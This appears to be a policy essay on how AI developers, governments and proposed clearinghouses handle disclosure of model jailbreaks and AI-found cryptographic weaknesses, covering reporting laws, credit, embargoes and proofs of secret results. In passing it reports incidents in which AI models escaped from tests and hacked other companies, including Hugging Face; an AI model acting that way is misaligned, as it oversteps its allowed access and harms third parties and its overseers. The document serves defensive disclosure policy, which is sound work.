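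The companies were cautious even though they shared a commercial interest. Meserole said that Forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify copying and had not discussed how to counter it, because of antitrust concerns. This is some evidence that their legal fears are genuine, since they had little other reason to hold back. But they would benefit from an antitrust exemption, which gives them a reason to emphasise those fears. Jointly shutting out a customer is also legally riskier than warning a rival about a jailbreak, because it can look like a boycott.

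### Why developers share

Reputation could explain the joint tests and the Mythos announcement, because both brought publicity. It is a weaker explanation for the Forum's confidential exchange, because a company can advertise its membership but outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks it contributes. Employees whose findings go to a rival's safety team may get no recognition outside their own company.

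Self-protection best explains why companies share information about copying. It may also explain why they share some jailbreaks, because a disaster involving one company's model could bring lawsuits or regulation for all of them. If self-protection is the motive, companies should be most willing to share flaws that could harm the whole industry and least willing to share findings that reveal a lead over competitors. The Forum's published examples fit this pattern, but there are too few to test it.

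The Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal. Reciprocity can overcome the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model if companies deal with one another repeatedly, but only if they notice when someone stops contributing. Suppose a company loses 2 units by sharing a finding, and each of the five other members gains 1. If all six share one finding per round, each has a net gain of 3 per round. If the exchange has a 90% chance of continuing after each round, each can expect a total of 30.

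A company that secretly withholds its findings gains 5 a round until the others notice and exclude it. If they have a 10% chance of noticing each round, it can expect about 26 in total, so sharing is better. If the chance is only 5%, it can expect about 34, so withholding is better.

The Forum's members may have little chance of noticing when a rival withholds findings, because they can't see what it has found. The Forum could help somewhat by privately telling members how many findings each company has contributed. But members still couldn't distinguish a company that had found nothing from one that had withheld everything it found.

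## What developers have told governments, and what the law requires

A government can hear from several developers in private and compare their accounts, which rivals in an information exchange cannot easily do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses their models had found. The main laws on reporting AI risks probably did not require either company to do so.

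### The cryptography findings

Anthropic handled its first cryptography results much as academics would. It told the designers of HAWK about its attack in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published on 28 July. On a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Anthropic's attack on AES was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but worked on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. Anthropic ended its announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model broke something that people relied on.

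VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that companies had been in private talks with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress toward cracking encryption. They had not yet done it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report citing two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, Google's has been at a standstill since November, and OpenAI's is also paused.

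The public warning came on 2 December, when NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. It mentioned recent disclosures by AI companies without naming them. Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves three days later. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They announced new safeguards to stop their models helping with such attacks, but did not announce a pause.

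*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) says that on 8 December the agency pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The evidence for the request therefore comes from anonymous sources, although several news organisations reported it.

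### Credit that outsiders cannot check

The July results earned Anthropic ordinary scientific credit because other people could test them. Anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key. The AES result needs expert checking. The model took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

The December announcement offers nothing comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell who was first, how large the advance was or how much of the work the models did. By announcing together, they in effect agreed to share credit for being first. This was probably good for safety, because either company would have had a reason to hurry if it had expected the other to announce alone, and hurrying makes leaks more likely.

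Outsiders have backed the two companies' claim. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid after the NSA had briefed the centre. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had also been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal". Credit here depends on a few trusted people vouching for a result that others cannot read. Their support is enough to build a company's reputation, and investors and rivals also learned that both companies have unreleased models capable of such work. It does much less for an individual researcher, who has no paper to show an employer and is not named in the announcement.

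Keeping the method secret did not hide everything about the attack. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions, including that of the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred from the NSA's advice which widely used algorithms were probably weaker than people had thought, and that the attack did not need a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but defenders cannot act on a warning unless they know roughly what to replace, and attackers can read the same advice. In the PHP case, a hint was enough for one company to find the flaw overnight. This mathematics has resisted experts for decades, so a hint may save an attacker much less time, at least if the attacker lacks a model as strong as the ones that made the discovery.

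### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that finders should disclose such results carefully and give defenders time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that this is not a reason to slow the research. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it in public and failed. A mathematical discovery may not stay within one country or a few companies, so a pause by responsible researchers leaves the discovery to others. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field doing well, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

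The government also has a reasonable argument. US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports. If the companies don't develop an attack, China can't steal it from them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

The most important factor is how soon others would make the same discovery. Two companies made it separately, apparently within months, which suggests that a third could. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If a Chinese laboratory were 90 days behind and kept working, a 60-day pause would shrink the American lead in cryptographic results to 30 days. The lead in general capability might not change, since the reported pause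 covers only cryptography.

Pausing some research also does less harm than pausing other research. Once defenders know they must abandon an algorithm, they learn little they need from a better attack on it. Testing the replacements is more useful, because a flaw found now could save everyone from migrating twice. On 30 November, during its reported pause, Anthropic published results on lattices, the mathematics behind several of those replacements. Goldwasser judged that the proposed attack would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten deployed systems, and thought the findings deserved scientists' serious attention. A rule that stopped such work would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

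The NSA is reportedly considering much wider restrictions. According to Geo News, these include security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and the agency seeing any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be binding. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. A researcher in that position could neither publish her result nor read it, which is worse than the harshest bug bounty NDA, and she might reasonably choose to work outside the United States. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue their work unrestricted.

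### Fable 5 and the next company's choice

Anthropic lost far more in June than the cryptography finders, who gave up some freedom to publish. The export controls that followed the Amazon researchers' report led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos came back first, to a limited group, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would weaken the country's position in the AI race.

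Dozens of security leaders objected for another reason. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research. He was probably overstating the case, since Fable 5 returned within three weeks. But a company deciding whether to report a jailbreak now has to consider that it could temporarily lose its best product.

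Suppose a company that reports has a chance *p* of a suspension. If it says nothing, the government finds out anyway with probability *d*, and then suspends the model with probability *s*. Counting only the cost of suspension, the company should report if

*p* < *d* × *s*.

If the government has a 40% chance of finding out about a jailbreak and a 50% chance of then suspending the model, staying silent carries a 20% risk of suspension, and reporting is worthwhile only if it carries a lower one. If a government reacts the same way however it learns of a jailbreak, silence always looks less risky, because the government might not find out. Companies have other reasons to report, including the harm an attack would do. Still, officials who want to hear about jailbreaks need to visibly favor companies that come forward over those that get caught.

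The precedent may also make developers more careful about whom they let test their models, and joint tests like those of 2025 may become harder to arrange. A company that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model could do the competitor great damage by telling the government first. Nobody has shown that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, meant to hurt the company.

Both companies in the cryptography case fared better. The White House publicized their joint statement, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised cooperation between companies and government. The weaknesses were in other people's systems, so suspending a product would not have removed them. A developer takes a greater risk when it reports a flaw in its own model's safeguards, even though it is best placed to fix that flaw.

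### What three laws require

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report certain events. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, sets more detailed deadlines. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027.

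| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Close to California's |
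| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass reports to other state bodies and the federal government | Similar to California's |
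| Duty to warn rivals | None | None; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Workers and contractors who report breaches of the Act | Staff who deal with critical safety risks | General state labour law |

These incident rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong. The Amazon jailbreak and the cryptographic weaknesses had hurt nobody, so none of the three would clearly have required an incident report. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 might have covered a serious jailbreak, because it included critical failures of a model's technical controls that gave evidence of greater risk. Later amendments brought the law close to California's wording.

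Other duties cover some findings before they cause harm. Under the EU code, a developer must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks, including its evaluation results, by the time it releases the model. It must update the report if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, as it might after someone finds a universal jailbreak. In California, large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover an unreleased model, but the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A mathematical weakness that researchers find using a model would probably fall outside the definition, since the model has neither attacked anybody nor escaped control.

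None of these laws gives a finder credit, and none requires an authority to tell other developers what it has learned. A company could report a jailbreak to EU authorities while rivals with the same flaw heard nothing. This is partly to protect confidentiality, since companies will say less if competitors can read their reports. But an authority could often warn rivals about a method without naming the company that reported it.

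### What employees can report

Employees may know about a finding that their managers want to keep quiet. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has run a confidential channel for these reports since November 2025. The directive protects whistleblowers only if they reasonably believe that somebody broke the law, so an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not qualify if the employer has met every legal duty.

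California gives that engineer more protection if her job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. The developer may not punish her for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. A software engineer without those duties who discovers the same danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

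New York left whistleblowing to its existing labour law, which protects current and former employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In all three places, an employee who warned a rival developer directly would have much weaker legal protection, even if the rival's model had the same flaw and its users were at risk.

### Would a broader duty help?

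A duty to report every dangerous capability finding would formally remove the choice to stay silent, which matters most for unreleased models. If the authority kept the reports confidential, the duty would also avoid the problem that compulsory publication causes in Ding's model, where rivals speed up after every warning.

But a company has to report only what it finds, and it decides how hard to look. In a hypothetical example, thorough testing has a 40% chance of revealing a dangerous capability and cursory testing has a 10% chance. If each reported finding costs the company $20 million in delays, the expected cost of delays is $6 million higher with thorough testing, not counting the tests themselves. Some companies would pay this because they want to know what their models can do. Others would test a little less, and an official counting reports might mistake the lower number for a sign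 that fewer models are dangerous.

The EU makes it harder for companies to avoid testing by requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. A company can still run weak tests, so regulators would need to check the quality of the tests as well as the results. The present incident rules give companies less reason to avoid testing, since they mostly depend on harm that somebody else may notice anyway, but they also catch fewer problems.

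California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but its stricter duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For those companies, the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is unlikely to persuade a company to report something if it thinks reporting could cost it weeks of sales, though lawsuits and bad publicity might. Companies that share voluntarily can report things no legislator thought of, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, but they can also stop whenever the government's response becomes too damaging to them.

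### When the government can use the finding

China's two-day reporting rule raised the worry that a state may exploit flaws before anyone fixes them, and the same worry applies to the United States. The NSA says it does both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so the same agency gains from breaking codes and from fixing them. Defense One (2026) reports that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos in August.

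The best-known precedent is EternalBlue, a method of exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft in early 2017. Someone who had obtained the tool published it soon afterward, and that May the WannaCry attackers used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many people had not installed it.

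In the cryptography case, the NSA warned the public, and VandeHei reports that it did so sooner than the companies expected. That counts against the idea that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself. But it could have used them before the warning, and it can still use them against anyone slow to migrate. This is harder to judge because the discovery dates were withheld. Those dates would help settle who deserves priority and show roughly how long the government knew before everyone else.

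Telling a civilian body as well as a spy agency gives a finder some protection, because one agency would find it harder to suppress the warning. This is one argument for a proposed US coordinator for dangerous AI capabilities. Telling several governments would give more protection, but it would also create more chances for a leak, and only one government could have the first look. Britain's cyber agency learned of the weaknesses from the NSA. Countries that the NSA did not brief had to work from the public warning.

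## Designs for a shared reporting body that keeps credit and limits spread

The laws in Europe, California and New York don't require authorities to pass warnings on to other developers, and several groups have proposed bodies that would pass them on. The proposals differ in who would run the body, whom it would tell and what a finder would get for reporting.

### A coordinator inside government

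A 2024 plan for coordinated disclosure would put a coordinator inside the US government to receive reports of dual-use capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that may also help defenders. Developers of the most powerful models would have to report these capabilities, and contractors, employees and independent researchers could report them voluntarily. The coordinator would send each serious report to a working group under the agency that knows the risk best. The groups would include private defenders, such as companies that make DNA to order.

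In one of the plan's examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, the government's cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and other agencies work with the developer to find and fix the weaknesses. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later but achieves very little with it.

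The plan budgeted about $8 million a year for a staff of 15 to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. It predates the surge of AI-generated reports to software maintainers, so the actual number of reports could be much higher.

The plan relies more on legal duties and legal protection than on credit, which suits a company better than a PhD student. It counts other AI companies among the defenders because they need to check their own models. The coordinator should tell them about a jailbreak, but telling them about a new capability in an unreleased model would give rivals the news that, in Ding's model, leads them to pursue it. The coordinator would have to withhold such findings from them, at least until release.

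*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that developers report even sooner, when a model first shows a milder ability that tends to precede a dangerous one. Government AI safety institutes would receive the reports, classify them if necessary and exchange them with their foreign counterparts. This gives defenders the most time, but early results also reveal the most about a developer's progress, and researchers cannot publish a finding once a government has classified it.

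### A clearinghouse for outside researchers

Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed a clearinghouse for people who find jailbreaks in released models. It would check who they are and accept reports all year. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a scale drawn up with all the leading developers, and outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were hazardous. The clearinghouse would then tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would pay the finder from a fund financed by the developers and help her publish under her own name.

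The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks people found in each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. This would give developers a reason to fix jailbreaks quickly even while the details were secret. The time to fix is a fairer measure than a simple count, which would make the most heavily tested model look worst.

Longpre and Appel described a similar hub in 2025, and FLARE-AI can already send a report to CERT/CC. But nobody yet runs a body that does all of this for jailbreaks.

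### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-launched coalition of more than 100 organisations, asked for comments on a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped draft the proposal, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

SAFE is mainly for incidents. Members would have to report cases in which an AI system broke into someone else's system or exposed confidential information, along with certain near misses. This would apply even if the AI had seemed to be attacking a simulation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the other deadlines: a confidential report to SAFE within four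 business days, a preliminary factual report to the public within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Government agencies could observe the exchange but not control it.

SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. NASA removes the names of people who report, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SAFE has no such safe harbour, so its members would take a legal risk mainly to learn from one another's failures. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but he was talking about companies that want to join. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, although the proposal followed incidents in which their models escaped from tests and hacked other companies. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI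 Alliance* lists SpaceXAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, as a partner.

The Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance on 2 September, but SAFE remained a proposal, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance was still inviting comments on SAFE that month on its site, *AI security has to be built in the open*.

| | Who reports | Who is told | What stays secret | What the finder gets |
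|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government coordinator | Developers by law, others by choice | US agencies, then chosen defenders | The capability, while defenders prepare | Legal protection |
| Clearinghouse | Outside researchers and users | All affected developers and governments | Everything during the embargo, then full prompts and harmful answers | Named credit and a bounty |
| SAFE | Member organisations | SAFE and affected organisations | The first report | Lessons from other members' incidents |

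### Attaching a duty to stop

*Coordinated Pausing* goes further than any of these by proposing that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause certain research and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after putting precautions in place and reaching agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, on an agreement among developers, on a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or on law.

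If rivals actually stop, the finder does not fall behind and the warning does not lead them to pursue the capability. But every developer would then have a reason to run weak tests, and its competitors would welcome that. A single auditor would reduce this problem. The main obstacle, as noted in the paper, is antitrust law, and the private lawsuit over an alleged slowdown shows that this concern is realistic.

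A clearinghouse would probably do better without such a duty. Companies that expected each report to halt their research would fight over every grade.

### Being first without publishing

A finder can establish priority by leaving a dated copy of her report with a trustworthy record-keeper. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, public recognition can go to the first person to file a valid report, even if the report is private. The weakness is that everyone must trust the record-keeper, who may want the credit too, as GISAID did in its quarrel over the first COVID-19 genome.

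A hash removes most of that need for trust. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same document always produces the same string, changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

The finder adds her name and a long random number to her report, computes a hash of the whole text and posts the hash somewhere that records the date. When the embargo ends, she publishes the report and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that she had the report on that date. Without the random number, someone who suspected what a short report said could test guesses against the hash. Galileo used an anagram in the same way to record his observation of Saturn before revealing it, though this was less secure.

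Hashes are a form of cryptography too, but the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December probably don't affect the common hash functions. One of the US government's post-quantum standards is built on those functions, and the companies said the standards were unaffected.

A hash doesn't prove that a jailbreak works. A dishonest finder could also post hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. A clearinghouse could solve both problems by testing each jailbreak before posting its hash in a public log. It couldn't backdate an entry to favour a friend, because other people would have copies of the log.

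In Ding's model, nobody uses a confidential channel if only publication earns credit. Developers could post a hash of each capability finding they report in confidence, which would let them claim credit years later, when the finding no longer helps a rival. They would need to post a hash every month, whether or not they had found anything, because posting only after a discovery would hint that they had made one.

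### Proving that a secret result is real

For some results, a finder can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In March 2026 Google's quantum computing team used one when announcing a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the team wanted to let outsiders check its claims without seeing the details of the attack.

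The proof showed that Google had a design of the stated size that gave correct answers on 9,024 test inputs, according to Symbolic Software (2026). A fixed procedure generated the inputs, so Google couldn't pick favorable ones. SecurityWeek reports that Google worked out this approach with the US government and proposed it as a model for others.

The security firm Trail of Bits soon exploited bugs in Google's proof software to produce a "proof" of an even better design that it did not have (*We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. By early June, other people had reproduced the secret design and improved on it, according to PostQuantum's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, wrote that the team had not expected the proofs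 to survive the year.

Google therefore got credit for a result that outsiders could check, and the secrecy lasted about two months. It is unclear whether the proof shortened that time by revealing exactly what was achievable.

Anthropic and OpenAI could not have published a proof like Google's in December without revealing more than they did. Google's proof hid the method but named the cryptography under attack, while the two companies named no affected algorithm, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out.

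A zero-knowledge proof of a jailbreak would be harder still, because it would have to cover everything the model computed in producing its answer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" in April for models with tens of billions of parameters. The computation required may be falling, since in October *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presented a more efficient kind of proof about the training of language models. But it is easier to let a clearinghouse try the jailbreak, because an outside researcher doesn't have the model weights needed to produce the proof, and no simple program can decide whether an answer about biological weapons would work.

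A developer can prove an evaluation result by running the test on secure hardware that certifies which model was tested and that nobody altered the result. A regulator could then trust the result without getting a copy of the model.

### From report to published credit

The researcher whose jailbreak works on models from companies A, B, C and D could use a clearinghouse like Barton-Cooper and Gleave's. The dates below are invented.

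On day 0 she files her report, and the clearinghouse sends her a dated receipt and logs the hash. She could instead have sold the jailbreak, posted it online or kept it while she looked for a stronger one. Paying something for narrower jailbreaks would give her less reason to wait, as the models of credit for partial results predict. A quick human reply matters too, because bounty hunters' biggest complaint was poor responsiveness.

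By day 3 the staff have tried the jailbreak on all four models. They need the companies' permission in advance because such tests breach the usual terms of use. At this stage the companies have their first chance to cheat, by arguing for a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers that grade their own reports to offer an appeal to an independent expert and to publish how often they overrule the expert. The same rules would help here.

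On day 5 the clearinghouse tells all four companies and the government. Company A could now hint to customers that its rivals have a problem, although it has the same one. The government is harder to restrain. Officials who learn that all four companies share the flaw have less reason to single one out, but they could restrict all four models. Companies would be safer if the government promised not to penalise them during the embargo for a flaw reported this way. No government has promised this, and after the Fable 5 suspension the companies may not cooperate without such a promise.

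The embargo lasts until day 35. Thirty days should be enough to fix models that run on a company's own servers, since Anthropic blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in under three weeks. Only seven parties know the secret: the researcher, the clearinghouse, the government and four companies. If each has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all seven do is 93%, compared with 37% for the 100 vendors in the PHP case.

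If Company D does nothing, the clearinghouse can announce on day 35 that D has left a serious jailbreak unfixed, without describing how the jailbreak works. This puts pressure on D and gives attackers little help. Someone else might report the same jailbreak on day 20. If only the first finder gets credit, the second has little reason to hold off publishing, so the clearinghouse should name everyone who reports independently before the embargo ends.

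After day 35, the staff test the models again and pay the researcher. The fund must already hold the money, because otherwise a company could refuse to pay for a finding that embarrassed it. The researcher publishes a general account under her own name and reveals the text she hashed, which contains no working prompts. Only vetted researchers receive the prompts, through tiered access like that provided by IBBIS.

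A researcher who reports a jailbreak to the clearinghouse could still post the prompts herself. Being barred from the clearinghouse would mean little to someone who has found only one jailbreak, so the clearinghouse could hold back part of the bounty for a year to discourage this. That would not stop someone who cares more about fame than money, but she could have posted the prompts even if the clearinghouse didn't exist.

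Rival companies have already agreed to fund a similar body. In June 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others backed Akrites, which coordinates fixes for flaws in widely used open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). They all depend on that software, so their support is weaker evidence that they would pay people to expose flaws in their own products. Membership also does not guarantee that a company will keep to an agreed release time. Chainguard, a founding member, released the PHP fix early four months later.

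### Theft, capture and exclusion

A clearinghouse would be an obvious target because it would hold working jailbreaks for several leading models. Even expert organisations get hacked, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into it. The best protection is to hold fewer jailbreaks at a time. If 100 reports arrived each year and the clearinghouse kept each for 30 days, it would have about eight at any time, instead of 100 if it kept them for a year. It would still need to save some old jailbreaks, because companies want them for training their safeguards and variations on a fixed jailbreak may still work. It could keep those on machines with no internet connection. The four companies also hold copies, so a thief could try to steal them there even if the clearinghouse were perfectly secure.

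Companies that pay for the clearinghouse might come to control it. The SAFE proposal says no single vendor should control its findings, but vendors could share an interest in low grades and long embargoes. Akrites invites organisations that contribute money or engineers, which leaves a lone researcher with little to offer. An endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS would help, because companies could not threaten to withdraw it after an unwelcome report. Giving finders and independent experts a majority on the board would also help, since they gain little from hiding a slow fix.

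Newcomers and foreign developers might get no warnings. The clearinghouse could warn every affected developer for free and base its fees on revenue, but then some companies that could afford the fees would not pay them. It could share its training data only with members to give companies a reason to pay.

If China treats jailbreaks as product flaws, its two-day rule would require Chinese developers to tell the ministry about a method that might still work on American models. To avoid this, the clearinghouse could test a Chinese company's model, tell the company that the model had failed, and provide the method once the other developers had a fix. The company's users would be exposed for longer, as FreeBSD's users were when FreeBSD learned late about Spectre and Meltdown. Chinese developers might reasonably decline to join on those terms.

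### When an embargo buys little

Some maintainers of free software doubt that embargoes are still worth the trouble. Jeremy Stanley, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026), was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith thought that Linux kernel developers and others agreed. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN, made the same objection to Akrites, arguing that secrecy might only delay fixes. Someone replied that a leading model alone won't be enough once the easy flaws are gone.

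The objection is strongest for flaws that people can find with a basic prompt. It supports a 30-day embargo over a 90-day one, but it doesn't justify immediate publication, because even a short embargo lets four companies fix a jailbreak before most attackers hear of it.

If company D's model were downloadable, existing copies would stay vulnerable however long the embargo lasted. This matters less for jailbreaks, because someone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and doesn't need a jailbreak. Nvidia concedes this risk while defending open models. The clearinghouse should therefore set the embargo by how long the other three companies need to fix their models. Keeping a model's weights private does not stop determined attackers, as Nvidia also argues, but it lets the company that runs the model block a method and close an attacker's account.

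When a downloadable model has a dangerous capability, anyone with a copy can run the same tests, and defenders can respond only by changing the systems it might be used to attack. Keeping the finding from them wastes time. A finding in a private model gives defenders a head start, because in mid-2026 downloadable models were about four to seven months behind private ones in cyber capabilities. A developer that kept the finding to itself for 90 days would use up between 43% and 75% of that head start. A coordinator should warn defenders immediately, even if the finder has to wait a year for public credit.
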